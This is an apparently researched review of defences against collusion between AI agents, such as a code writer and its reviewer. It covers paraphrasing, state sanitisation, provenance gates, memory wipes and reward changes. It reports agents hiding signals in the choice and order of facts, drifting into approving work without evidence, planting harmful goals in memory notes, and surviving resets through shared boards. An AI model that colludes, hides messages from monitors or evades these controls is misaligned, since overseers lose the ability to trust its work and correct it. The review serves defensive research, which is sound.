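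Engineers can require the monitor to identify the steps behind each alarm, so that a person or another model can check those steps. If the monitor raises no alarm, there are no steps to check, and the engineers would have to read a random sample of the trajectories it cleared.

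## Paraphrasing messages and cleaning shared state

A monitor helps only if it detects the collusion. Engineers can also rewrite the agents' messages or clean the files and notes they share, even if they don't suspect collusion. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that restrictions on shared state and permissions may be necessary because they can limit the harm even when nobody has identified the collusion. But the same sentence can contain both a signal and useful information, so removing one often damages the other.

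### What a paraphrase removes and what it leaves

Motwani and colleagues derive their limit on paraphrasing from a model in which an agent first chooses a fact to state and then chooses words for it. An ideal paraphraser chooses new words for the same fact, so any signal that survives must come from the choice of fact. They expect real agents to communicate less than the limit allows, partly because a receiver can't always tell which fact a sentence expresses. For example, "she has wings" might describe a bird or be a metaphor.

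The choice of facts can still carry enough information for collusion. Suppose the writer in the running example has noticed 20 true and relevant things about the project and has room for five in the notes file. It can choose five in 15,504 ways, which can encode up to 13.9 bits, and order them in 120 ways, which can encode up to another 6.9. Identifying one change in 2,000 takes only 11 bits. Paraphrasing the entries one by one preserves both the selection and the order, and sorting them removes only the information in the order. These figures are upper limits because an honest writer would find some selections much more natural than others.

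Paraphrasing does not prevent the other two forms of coordination. A readable request to approve a change keeps its meaning when reworded, and a tacit convention involves no message to paraphrase.

The nearest equivalent to paraphrasing for code is an automatic formatter, which gives every file the same layout. It removes the writer's choice of spacing and line breaks but leaves the names, the structure and the order of the writer's changes. A model could rewrite the code more thoroughly, but it might introduce bugs, and the reviewer would then be judging the rewrite instead of the writer's work.

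### How well paraphrasing has worked in tests

Paraphrasing removes much of the information encoded in wording, but short messages can survive. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, cites 2023 experiments by Roger and Greenblatt in which paraphrasing limited their codes to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, the 8 bits needed to identify one of 200 changes would fit in roughly 450 words of notes. Denamganaï also cites Mathew and colleagues (2025), who found that one-bit signals optimised against paraphrasers still got through more than 90% of the time.

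*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest test, which used GPT-5.6 Sol. Rewriting an agent's messages cut its partner's success at recovering a secret from 98.8% to 45%, compared with 25% for guessing. However, three new pairs of agents still learned to communicate when messages were rewritten from the start. Some rewrites also changed facts, for example by describing available logs as under active review.

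Errors like this do damage when agents depend on each other's messages. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report a test on ChatDev, a system in which language-model agents develop software by talking to one another. The agents tried to build five games, with ten runs per game under each condition. Without paraphrasing, 15 of the 50 runs passed and 16 failed completely. With plain paraphrasing, 4 passed and 30 failed completely. With a paraphraser that took the context into account, 3 passed and 33 failed completely. A drop from 15 passes to 4 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, but the difference between 4 and 3 is too small to be meaningful. Hidden channels remained even with paraphrasing.

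The ChatDev result probably comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, because Schroeder de Witt and colleagues appear to have taken it from a September 2024 blog post, *Secret Collusion: Will We Know When to Unplug AI?* Current models may paraphrase with less damage, and current agents may cope better with badly worded messages. The factual changes in the GPT-5.6 Sol test suggest that the problem remains.

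A paraphraser could go further and change what a message says, but it would have to identify which facts matter. Motwani and colleagues give the example of an agent whose order of work depends on events the paraphraser can't observe. The paraphraser therefore can't determine whether the agent mentioned one thing before another because of those events or to send a signal.

The paraphraser can also be trained to expose a hidden message. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) measures how much more usable information a message gives its receiver than it gives an overseer. A paraphraser can narrow this gap by taking information away from the receiver or by making it readable to the overseer. On a simple coin-flip task, a paraphraser trained to narrow the gap while preserving the receiver's performance did both. This approach would suit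 the running example, since the engineers want the reviewer to keep the useful content. Nobody has yet shown that it works on long trajectories.

### Paraphrasing a copy to test for a code

Engineers can avoid the damage to the agents' work by paraphrasing only logged copies of their messages. Denamganaï uses such copies to test whether an agent reacts to the wording of a message. The method replays the prompt that the agent originally received, once with the original message and once with a paraphrase, and compares what the agent does. If p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of action a in the two cases, the difference between them is

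TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

which is 0 if the agent behaves identically and 1 if its behaviour has nothing in common. The method then repeats the replay with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that has the public history but not the agent's private instructions or notes. Subtracting the outsider's score from the agent's gives a measure of how much the agent relies on a private code.

Denamganaï gave some pairs of sellers in simulated markets a code. The result was between 0.48 and 0.59 when a code was in use and between −0.10 and −0.01 when there was none. A language model that read only the speaker's messages answered "no" in all 50 markets. Another that read every seller's messages wrongly flagged 9 of the 10 markets without collusion.

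The test would be harder to use on the writer and reviewer. The reviewer starts each change with a fresh context, so it has no private notes to withhold from an outsider. If the secret code comes from habits that all copies of the model share, the outsider will react to the wording as the reviewer does, and the difference will be close to zero. The engineers could use a different model as the outsider, but the two models might react differently for reasons unrelated to collusion. They could also look at the reviewer's score without subtracting the outsider's, since a reviewer whose verdict on a change depends on the exact wording of a note is unreliable whether or not it is colluding. The test can't detect a signal in the choice of facts, because the paraphrase keeps them.

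### Fixed formats and rebuilt files

State sanitization means rewriting, normalising, rebuilding or deleting shared state before another agent reads it. Engineers can apply it to every shared item in the matrix of possible carriers, not just messages.

A fixed format leaves an agent fewer ways to express the same thing. Suppose a tool for opening tickets accepts only a component, a priority and a test name. The software can sort these fields, fill in the defaults and reject anything else, so the order and wording no longer vary. The values can still carry a signal. A field with 16 permitted values can carry up to 4 bits, so two tickets could carry 8 bits in that field, enough to identify one of 200 changes. The engineers can reduce this by having the software fill in any value it can compute, such as the component a file belongs to.

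Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a system of this kind that Abdelnabi and colleagues built for travel-planning agents. One filter converts free-form requests into a fixed format, another withholds private data that the task doesn't require, and a third checks each proposed action. Together they cut leaks of private data from 70% to under 2%. The attacks came from outside parties, so the result doesn't show how well the filters would work against two agents working together to pass a signal. Agents limited to a fixed format also can't discuss problems that its designer didn't foresee, and being able to do so is a large part of why developers let agents communicate in ordinary language.

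Rebuilding works for files that a program can regenerate. The engineers could delete the build cache and compile the code again on a machine that neither agent can change, so that nothing the writer left in the cache reaches the reviewer. This takes computing time and slows every review. Any signal in the source code itself would remain and pass into the rebuilt files.

### Separate stores, rules for memory and delayed delivery

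Giving each agent its own store and credentials removes a shared place to leave messages. Cleaning alone is weaker, as OpenAI found when the message board returned after responders replaced the repository. Separate credentials also make it possible to tell which agent wrote what, even in a store that several agents have to share. However, agents with separate stores can't build on one another's discoveries, so the reviewer might spend an hour diagnosing a broken test that the writer already understands. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that authenticating and encrypting every request between agents does not rule out covert channels. A writer with permission to submit code can still put a signal in the code.

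Where agents need a common memory, engineers can restrict what goes into it. They might allow entries about failing tests and build commands but not about how a reviewer should judge a change. This would keep out a readable request for approval and make it harder for a lenient rule to spread between reviewers. In *StegoMemory* (2026), 12 of the 13 models tested lost more hidden content when writing to memory than when reading from it, which suggests that the writing step is a good place for controls.

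A different model can also summarise the entries before anyone reads them. Unlike a paraphraser, it selects which facts to keep, so the writer has less control over what remains. It is also less likely than a copy of the writer to share the writer's habits. But the writer can still influence a summary by making some facts look important, and a summary can omit a detail that the reviewer needs.

Delaying or batching delivery disrupts signals hidden in the timing and order of messages. The engineers could collect all new notes, remove the timestamps, sort the entries and release them once a session. The NRL Pump, which Kang and Moskowitz designed at the US Naval Research Laboratory in the 1990s, uses the same idea. It passes messages from a less secret computer to a more secret one. The sender needs an acknowledgement for each message, and the receiver could leak secrets by varying how quickly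 it sends them. The Pump therefore stores each message and sends the acknowledgement itself, after a random delay based on the receiver's recent average speed. This leaves only a small timing channel while keeping the link fast and reliable.

The delay from batching is a bigger problem for coding agents, because a warning about a broken test is most useful before the next review. Batching also leaves the contents of the notes unchanged.

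### What proof of origin can and cannot show

Engineers can also record where each memory entry came from and control what it may influence. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a memory system that treats content as trusted only if the user typed it or a reviewer, either a person or a model, approved it at a confirmation gate. A protected agent plans and uses tools, but it receives untrusted memory only as opaque references that it can pass along without reading. A second model can read the memory but has no tools. When the protected agent needs the content behind a reference, the gate shows the reviewer the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction.

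Jiang and colleagues prove two guarantees and check the proofs for a single user in Lean, a proof-checking language. Both guarantees assume that the system labels sources correctly, never alters stored entries and displays them faithfully.

- Every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either one the user typed or one that someone approved in exactly that form for that tool.
- Take any two runs with the same starting point, user input, randomness and schedule. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both, the protected agent behaves identically, whatever else is in memory.

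The second guarantee is a form of Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference, with an exception for what the gate displays.

The tests used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which harmful content enters memory through a tool and takes effect in a later session. Attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time against unprotected memory. With PerMIT, they succeeded 0 to 10% of the time when the gate accepted everything, and never when a model made the decisions. PerMIT also made the agents somewhat less useful. On a combined measure of seven abilities, the four models tested scored 86 to 96% when the gate always decided correctly, 79 to 90% when each model made the gate's decisions itself, and 50 to 77% when the weaker of two small verifiers for each model made them.

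PerMIT protects against outsiders who plant content, but two colluding agents can still pass signals through it. The second guarantee limits influence to what the gate displays, but the displayed text can carry a hidden meaning. Suppose the writer signals the reviewer by choosing between two true notes, and adds the one saying that the payment tests are slow. The gate shows the exact sentence and its source, an engineer sees nothing wrong and approves it, and the signal reaches the reviewer without violating either guarantee. Jiang and colleagues state that trust in their system means provenance and authorization, not factual correctness. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues similarly point out that digital signatures can establish where data came from but not whether it was truthful or harmless at the start.

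Provenance is more useful against readable channels, because an engineer at the gate would see both a request for approval and the name of the agent that wrote it. If the engineers later discover flawed changes, they can also look up which notes the reviewer had read before approving them and remove everything from the same writer.

The gate is weaker if the model operating it is a copy of the model that writes the entries. PerMIT can also share an entry among many users once enough of them have endorsed it. In simulations, correlated mistakes among reviewers made harmful entries more likely to be approved, so ten endorsements from copies of one model may be worth little more than one. Jiang and colleagues recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users. They also suggest reviewing the joint meaning of combined entries, which matters when a signal is spread over several notes,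 but they have not yet tested this against attacks.

### What cleaning would cost the notes file

In the running example, the notes file might contain failing tests, build commands, reasons for past decisions and warnings to the reviewer. The table shows each method applied to this file.

| Method | What it removes | What can still carry a signal | Useful information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Wording | Choice and order of facts | Exact error messages and commands, unless the paraphraser leaves them alone |
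| Fixed, sorted fields | Wording, layout and order | The values | Reasons, and warnings that fit no field |
| Rebuilding the notes from test results | The writer's choice of what to report | The effects of the writer's code on the tests | Anything the tests don't record, such as why an earlier approach failed |
| A separate file for each agent | The notes as a route between the agents | Code and repository history | The writer's warnings and the reviewer's advice |
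| Rules on permitted topics | Readable requests and lenient rules | Choice among permitted facts | Legitimate advice on how to review unusual code |
| Summary by a different model | Most wording and minor details | The main points | Rare details that turn out to matter |
| Delivery once a session | Timing and, with sorting, order | The contents | Warnings needed during the session |

The engineers can combine methods, but even a small remaining capacity for hidden signals adds up over many rounds. Ghanem measures this capacity in bits per round. If cleaning leaves only 0.05 bits per change, 2,000 changes can still carry 100 bits, enough to identify nine of those changes. However, the reviewer may not be able to read such a faint signal.

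A sensible compromise is to treat the parts of the file differently. A program can generate the list of failing tests and the build commands, and the engineers can write the review rules. The writer's explanations can go to the engineers instead of the reviewer. This removes most of the writer's free choices from the notes while keeping the facts that the reviewer uses most often. The main drawback is that the reviewer will probably reject some sound changes because it doesn't know why the writer made them.

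Too many such rejections could deprive the reviewer of the writer's explanations and lead it to approve work without evidence. Agents in the verification game drifted into this habit when they had too little room to send the evidence that the rule required. Cleaning would not remove the habit, but the engineers can reduce the risk by giving the reviewer direct access to complete test logs from a machine the writer can't change.

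## What context resets and memory wipes do to collusion

Cleaning shared files doesn't erase what the agents remember, but engineers can do that by resetting one or both agents. In the most thorough test so far, a complete wipe ended collusion that had continued after the agents stopped being rewarded for it, while partial wipes often failed. A reset agent can still relearn its old arrangement from any file the reset didn't clear.

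### The peer-verification game

The test uses the verification game described earlier, in which agents drift into approving each other's work without the evidence that the rule requires. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, ran a version in which each episode has four stages:

1. Each agent checks a different Python function against its specification and records whether it has a bug.
2. The agents exchange evidence in two rounds. Each sends one message per round, of at most 200 characters.
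3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows it to accept only on the basis of the other's complete log of tool calls.
4. Each agent learns its reward and whether the verdicts were right, then writes a private reflection.

The logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, which is again too long to send, so the agents should always reject. Both agents keep the full record of earlier episodes in context.

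An agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches whether the other agent's work was correct, and another 10 if the other agent's verdict on its work is right. Luo and colleagues calculate the average reward for each verdict when an agent has no log to check. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting earns 10p points and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). In their runs p was 87%, so accepting earns 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3. The agents are instructed to maximise reward while complying with the rule, so they aren't free to accept, but the better they are at their tasks, the more points they lose by complying.

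The habit of accepting develops in an agent's memory. Luo and colleagues found that 98 of 100 agents running on the model Qwen3.6 had written a reflection relaxing the rule before they first accepted without a log. Agents that were still rejecting accepted in the next episode 64% of the time after such a reflection, and 11% of the time otherwise. A memory wipe is therefore an obvious remedy to try.

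### Resuming one history under many conditions

Cahyono let pairs of agents play with the reward in place until both had accepted each other's work in two episodes, then saved the full history. There were 15 histories from each of three models, GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Cahyono resumed each of the 45 histories under every main intervention, usually for five more episodes. The experiment had 1,325 runs in all. Since every intervention starts from the same histories, differences between their results can't come from how a pair's collusion began.

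An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept. Pairs that never received a reward did not collude in any of 450 episodes, so fresh agents follow the rule by default. The table shows the share of collusive episodes after each change.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
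| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents needed the reward to start colluding but not to continue. One DeepSeek agent, told that the reward had ended, reasoned, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept," although the protocol required it to reject. Only GPT-6-Luna colluded noticeably less after the notice, but the drop appeared in just 8 of its 15 histories and could be chance. Also deleting the instruction to maximise reward made no further difference, and the collusion rate was 59%.

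The penalty had little effect on collusion until a message explained it. The explanation reduced GPT-6-Luna's collusion in all 15 histories, but the other two models mostly kept colluding. A notice can work better on other tasks. In a small test with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents answering questions from a database colluded in 1 of 25 episodes after being told that the reward had ended.

To test whether the agents were simply repeating their latest verdict, Cahyono cut histories off before the first mutual acceptance, when the agents had mostly been rejecting, and changed the rule to allow acceptance based on a summary. The agents accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts. Since they could abandon an old verdict as soon as the rule changed, something more specific than a habit of repeating verdicts kept the colluding pairs accepting. Cahyono describes it as a belief, stored in each agent's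 record, that a summary is enough evidence.

### How much memory is enough

A full wipe removes everything the agents know, so engineers would prefer to delete only the part that sustains the collusion. Cahyono tried this by removing one part of both agents' memory when the reward stopped, without telling them about the reward.

| Removed from memory | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
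| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Past messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Collusion continued after eight of the nine partial wipes. That count slightly understates their effect, since collusion fell to 26% and 45% in two of the eight. The part that must be wiped to stop collusion differs from model to model, so an engineer would not know in advance whether a particular partial wipe would work. Deleting old messages stopped collusion completely in GPT-6-Luna but had no effect on DeepSeek.

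One part of memory can also sustain collusion when another is removed. Removing only the reflections left GPT-6-Luna's collusion rate at 66%, and removing only the reasons left it at 26%, but removing both brought it down to 3%. Some Gemini pairs had begun colluding after openly agreeing in their messages to accept each other's summaries. When Cahyono deleted the messages, these pairs still colluded in 96% of episodes, compared with 22% for the Gemini pairs that had drifted into collusion, probably because the agents had restated the agreement elsewhere, for example when justifying their verdicts. Only five pairs had made such an agreement, but it is plausible that engineers who delete the message containing an agreement may miss copies of it elsewhere.

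Reflections mattered little here, but Luo and colleagues found that they led up to almost every first acceptance. Reflections may help an agent reason its way into accepting at first, after which the record of having accepted keeps it doing so. This is only a guess, because the two teams mostly studied different models.

Forgetting the oldest episodes as new ones arrive was more successful, at least in a small test on five GPT-6-Luna histories. After the rewards stopped without announcement, pairs that remembered only their last two episodes stopped colluding at once, even though those two included their latest mutual acceptance. Pairs that remembered five episodes colluded in 24% of the first five episodes after the rewards stopped and in none of the next five. Pairs with full memory colluded in 72% of episodes throughout.

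Collusion under the five-episode limit faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. So for this model, remembering unrewarded collusion wasn't enough to sustain it. This is encouraging because a memory limit still lets agents keep their most recent work. But a limit may not help while the reward continues, since the agents would always have some rewarded episodes in memory. It also may not help with DeepSeek, which kept colluding whichever part of its memory Cahyono removed.

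### Replacing one of the two agents

An engineer might instead wipe or replace only the agent that a monitor has flagged. Wiping and replacing are the same in the game, since either way a fresh agent takes over the seat under the old name and the partner keeps its memory.

After the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted work without the log, so no pair colluded. But the remaining colluder still accepted such work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The newcomer seems to have had some influence, because with their old partners, GPT-6-Luna colluders had accepted such work 88% of the time and Gemini colluders 100%. Telling GPT-6-Luna colluders about the replacement changed nothing, and they never mentioned it in the 146 reasons they gave for their verdicts.

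These figures understate the problem for code review, because the game counts collusion only when both agents accept, while a flawed change in the running example needs only the reviewer's approval. If the engineers replaced the writer but kept a lenient reviewer with its memory intact, flawed changes would still get through, even though the collusion would have ended by Cahyono's definition.

The result also differs from economists' findings on simpler pricing programs. Cahyono cites work showing that programs which learn prices by trial and error stop colluding when paired with a new rival, because each has adapted to the rival it trained with. But a language model that treats summaries as good enough can do so with any partner.

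When one colluder was replaced with a fresh agent and the reward continued, collusion returned. Pairs with one remaining GPT-6-Luna colluder reached two mutual acceptances within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs did so in all 15 runs under both conditions. The newcomer always started by rejecting, then learned to accept from the reward, as any fresh agent would. Because its partner was already accepting, only the newcomer had to learn.

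Bringing in a different model slowed the return of collusion in some cases but did not prevent it. Collusion formed again in 69 of 90 runs with a newcomer from another model, while fresh pairs of the same two models colluded in 38 of 90. Much depended on the newcomer's model. DeepSeek newcomers joined in quickly, whereas pairs that combined GPT-6-Luna with Gemini colluded again in only 13 of 30 runs. Engineers who replace a reviewer with another model should therefore first check how readily the new model goes along with collusion when it is fresh.

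### How far these results reach

Most pairs in this experiment had arrived at a tacit convention, and nine of the 45 had made an open agreement in messages anyone could read. None used a hidden code. A wipe would probably also end a code two agents had invented together, since fresh agents would not know it. It would not remove habits that copies of a model share, so a code based on those habits could come back after every wipe. Resets might still make such a code harder to use, because a reviewer that forgets each session can't piece together a signal spread over several sessions unless the earlier parts remain in files it can read.

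The collusion was also mild. In another test on ten GPT-6-Luna histories, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and a truthful answer reduced the partner's score by 10 points. The colluders had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work in those episodes, yet none lied to the auditor. They also accepted only 2 of 27 pieces of faulty work that their partner had admitted might be wrong. These agents had relaxed one rule that they couldn't satisfy and otherwise behaved much as before. Agents that set out to deceive their developers might protect their arrangement against a wipe, for instance by writing it down somewhere else, but this experiment doesn't show how often that would happen.

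The rates may be somewhat too high, since Cahyono used only pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes, and pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily. All the main results come from one game with short coding tasks.

Another limitation is that the agents kept complete transcripts, while long-running agents often work from summaries or look up old entries as needed. Summarising might lose the habit, or reduce it to a short rule that is easier to follow. *Memory Contagion* (2026) provides some evidence that condensing memory doesn't solve the problem. In its experiments, agents learned from a biased evaluator and saved their experience in a shared store. Later agents that used the store picked up the bias even when the condensing step was perfect. A preference for length spread this way, but a bias towards authority did not in 15 controlled runs, so some habits probably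 pass through stored memory much more easily than others.

### Resetting an agent leaves its surroundings unchanged

In the game, everything an agent knew about earlier episodes was in its context, so a wipe removed all of it. Real agents usually leave traces elsewhere. OpenAI's agents ran in containers, isolated environments that sometimes crashed and restarted from an earlier state. METR points out that such a reset would also have rolled back the agent's own memory but left its messages on the board. Agents seem to have used this, since some occasionally backed up their notes on the board to preserve them through resets. A later group of agents, outside the period METR studied, rediscovered the board and adopted the earlier agents' practice of signing messages.

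An agent can also pick up an old convention from a record that nobody meant as a message. In a pilot experiment, Cahyono wiped the memory and chat of sellers in a simulated auction. The sellers then read the public list of past trades and kept asking the same price. Prices were clearly above the competitive level in only one of the five auctions, so the experiment is weak evidence about collusion, but it shows how a group can keep a convention that none of its members remembers.

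In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) measured how well a goal survives after the agent that held it is gone. They instructed one agent to pursue an unwanted goal, such as deleting a team's only copy of its documentation, in a session where it could not act on it. A second agent with ordinary instructions then started an unrelated task in a session where the unwanted action was possible. It received only the stored notes from the first agent.

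Das and colleagues compared defences on 156 combinations of model and scenario. The second agent carried out the first agent's goal in 71% of runs. It never did so when the first agent also had ordinary instructions. Having another model screen each note before storage reduced the rate from 71% to 34%. Das and colleagues then removed the memory tool and left only ordinary files. The first agent wrote its goal into a file in 74% of sessions, but the second acted on it in only 11% of runs.

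That drop happens mainly because the software loads memory into every new session automatically, whereas an agent has to find and open a file while it works. Engineers who can't clear everything should therefore start with whatever loads automatically, which in the running example is the notes file.

Newer memory entries don't reliably bury a bad one. In ten tests, Das and colleagues inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions, which could add entries to the memory but not delete any. The memory grew considerably in eight of the tests, and in five of those eight, the goal in the bad entry stayed almost as effective as at the start. The three goals that faded were the most harmful. In one of those three cases, an agent in an intervening session had noticed the entry and added a warning that it was malicious. A harmless-looking habit, such as being lenient about missing logs, is less likely to provoke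 such a warning.

Upgrading to a better model doesn't remove the notes that earlier models left either. GPT-5.6 Sol acted on one of the most harmful goals in 5 of 8 runs when the weaker GPT-5 Mini had written the note, compared with 1 of 8 when another instance of GPT-5.6 Sol had written it. The weaker model was more likely to write such a note.

These experiments show what is possible more than what is common. Das and colleagues induced the bad goals through instructions and searched for wording that would produce the behaviour. The second agent followed an instruction it had found in its own notes and was not colluding with anyone. A note telling a reviewer to be lenient would reach the reviewer in the same way.

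Clearing both the agents' memory and their surroundings may not be enough to stop collusion. The message board at OpenAI reappeared among new agents two days after the switch to an empty repository, possibly because their model had learned in training to leave notes in shared places. A memory wipe would not remove such a habit, because it is stored in the model's weights.

### Full, partial and scheduled resets

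Fully wiping both agents' memories was the only memory change that ended collusion in all three models, but the reward had stopped in those runs. When Cahyono wiped both agents and let the reward continue, the wiped pairs colluded in 12% of the next five episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 79% with DeepSeek and 16% with Gemini. Unlike repairing the rule or training the agents to follow it, a wipe leaves the reason to collude in place, so engineers who rely on wipes have to repeat them.

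How often they would need to do so depends on how quickly the habit forms. The pairs whose histories Cahyono used took about six episodes on average to reach their second mutual acceptance with GPT-6-Luna, three with DeepSeek and nearly seven with Gemini. Luo and colleagues publish the course of ten runs with an untrained Qwen3.6, episode by episode, from which one can estimate the effect of a schedule. If every stretch between resets went like the beginning of those runs, the pair would collude as follows:

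| Both agents reset | Collusive episodes |
|---|---|
| Every 2 episodes | 5% |
| Every 3 episodes | 10% |
| Every 5 episodes | 32% |
| Every 10 episodes | 65% |

A single lenient agent appears sooner than a colluding pair. In the same runs, no agent accepted without the log in the first episode, but more than half had done so by the third. If one reviewer's approval is enough, as in the running example, even resetting every three episodes could be too late.

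The reviewer in that example already starts every change with a fresh context, the strictest reset schedule possible, but a lenient rule in the notes file would undo the effect of the resets. The engineers would have to keep such rules out of the file or clear it along with the reviewer's context.

Luo and colleagues object that restricting an agent's history takes away what makes it useful for long projects, and Das and colleagues call persistent storage essential to useful agents. Neither team measures how much work would be lost in a wipe. Cahyono's experiment doesn't measure this either. Each of its tasks was new and self-contained, so agents probably lost little useful information when their memory was wiped. A coding agent would lose much more, such as why an earlier approach failed or which parts of the project are fragile.

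Memory wipes disrupt the writer more than the reviewer. The writer builds on its earlier work, while the reviewer mainly needs the change, the test results and the engineers' criteria, so it makes sense to wipe the reviewer often and the writer rarely. A reviewer without memory can't learn from its real mistakes, but the engineers can correct those by changing its instructions. The bigger drawback is that a writer with a long memory may learn what fresh reviewers tend to let through, because every instance of the reviewer starts with the same weaknesses. Resetting the writer at the end of a session would limit this, but the writer would have to repeat some work.

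Partial resets use the fewest resources, but their effects are the hardest to predict. They are reasonable when the engineers can test the result, for example by giving the reviewer changes with missing logs after the reset and checking that it rejects them. In Cahyono's game, such a test would have shown immediately that deleting old messages had worked on GPT-6-Luna but not on DeepSeek.

A wipe also helps only if fresh agents behave well. In another of Cahyono's pilots, two simulated firms had settled on prices near the monopoly level. Replacing one of them mostly ended that pattern, but only because fresh firms started with even higher prices. The engineers should know how a fresh reviewer treats flawed changes before relying on resets to restore its judgment.

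Engineers could also wipe an agent's memory only when a monitor raises an alarm. But when collusion is rare, most alarms may be false, so engineers would often wipe the memory of honest agents. Archiving the memory instead of deleting it would let them restore it after a false alarm.

An archive also preserves the evidence. Container resets are part of the reason many of METR's transcripts have gaps, but OpenAI kept the compromised repository's storage when it took the service offline in July. A monitor that combines evidence from ten sessions needs the records of all ten, so engineers should store trajectories where resetting the agents can't erase them.

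## Removing the reason to collude

Engineers have to repeat memory wipes because a wipe doesn't remove the agents' reason to collude. In the verification game, the agents have that reason because the reward favours accepting while a rule requires rejecting. Engineers can instead change the reward or make the rule possible to follow. Both approaches let the agents keep their memory, but they depend on conditions that many real projects don't meet.

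### How accurate feedback teaches agents to collude

As before, let p be the probability that a peer's work is correct. Accepting unseen work earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p), so accepting earns more points whenever p is above one half. The feedback accurately shows whether each verdict matched the quality of the work, but not whether the reviewer had evidence, which is what the rule is about. A lucky guess therefore earns as many points as a careful check.

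The advantage of accepting is 10(2p − 1) points, which is 7.4 at the 87% that Luo and colleagues measured and would be 9 at 95%. Pairs that are better at their tasks should therefore collude more, but models follow this pattern only loosely. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues set aside for testing, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks (91.5%) and colluded in 82% of episodes. Gemma 4 31B solved 86% but colluded in only 14%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 83.5% and colluded in 85%. Models seem to differ a lot in how readily they break a rule to gain points.

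### Why a penalty for wrong approvals has to grow

An obvious remedy is to penalise agents for accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues work out how large the penalty has to be, using a simpler reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Accepting faulty work costs an extra λ. Without the log, the average rewards are:

- accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)
- reject: (1 − p) − p

Rejecting pays more only if

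λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

At p = 0.87, the penalty must exceed about 11 times the reward for a correct verdict. The required penalty grows without limit as p approaches 1, because the penalty applies only when the peer makes a mistake, which happens less often as p rises.

Engineers could instead penalise every approval given without the log, whether or not the work was faulty. This penalty only has to exceed 10(2p − 1) points, which is at most 10. The table converts both penalties to the game's points.

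| Share of peer's work that is correct | Penalty needed for accepting faulty work | Penalty needed for any approval without the log |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 5 |
| 87% | 57 | 7.4 |
| 95% | 180 | 9 |
| 99% | 980 | 9.8 |

Cahyono deducted 10 points for every approval without the log, which is enough to make rejecting better on average, yet most pairs kept colluding. One reason may be that both verdicts scored zero when the peer's work was correct, since accepting earned 10 points and lost 10, while rejecting earned nothing. The scores differed only when the work was faulty, which an agent would seldom have seen in the test's four episodes. A larger penalty might have worked better, but DeepSeek and Gemini mostly kept colluding even when a message explained the penalty, so its size is probably not the whole explanation.

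Penalties have worked better when they applied from the start. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), pairs of simulated firms set prices for 300 periods. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, firms whose prompt told them to avoid actions that undermine profitability averaged 0.57. A warning in the prompt that the market was monitored lowered this to 0.24. Deducting expected damages from the firms' profits lowered it to 0.08, although the firms saw only the reduced profits and not the formula. These figures come from seven runs per condition with one older model, DeepSeek-V3.1. *Institutional AI* (2026) also found that enforced rules were more effective than a prohibition in the prompt at keeping simulated firms from dividing up a market.

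Garra's simulated regulator could calculate damages because it knew the competitive price. Where nobody can measure the harm directly, a developer could pay agents to report each other. In *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each simulated robot puts down a deposit, which it loses if another robot exposes it as a colluder. The deposits fund the rewards for reporting, and a robot that makes a false report loses a deposit too. With the models' randomness turned off, a deposit worth ten tasks' pay ended collusion among robots running on Gemini, but ending it among robots running on DeepSeek took twice as much. Removing the reward for reporting made the deposits less effective. For example, collusion among GPT robots at a deposit of 500 rose from 53% to 67%.

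Rewarding agents for reporting violations is an interesting idea because agents can recognise a violation and still take part in it. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. However, Liu and colleagues assume that an honest manager can verify each report by watching what the accused robots do next. An engineer who received a report about a suspicious pattern of code changes might not be able to verify it this way.

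### Making the rule possible to follow

Cahyono also tried removing the conflict itself by telling colluding pairs that the character limit no longer applied and that they could send complete logs. For the next three episodes, Cahyono made one agent's work faulty and counted how often the other agent accepted it. Colluding reviewers accepted faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Reviewers with wiped memories never accepted it.

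Removing the reason to collude was the only change in the experiment that worked on all three models without deleting any memory, and it didn't require anyone to catch the collusion first. But the test contained only faulty work, so an agent that rejected everything would also have passed.

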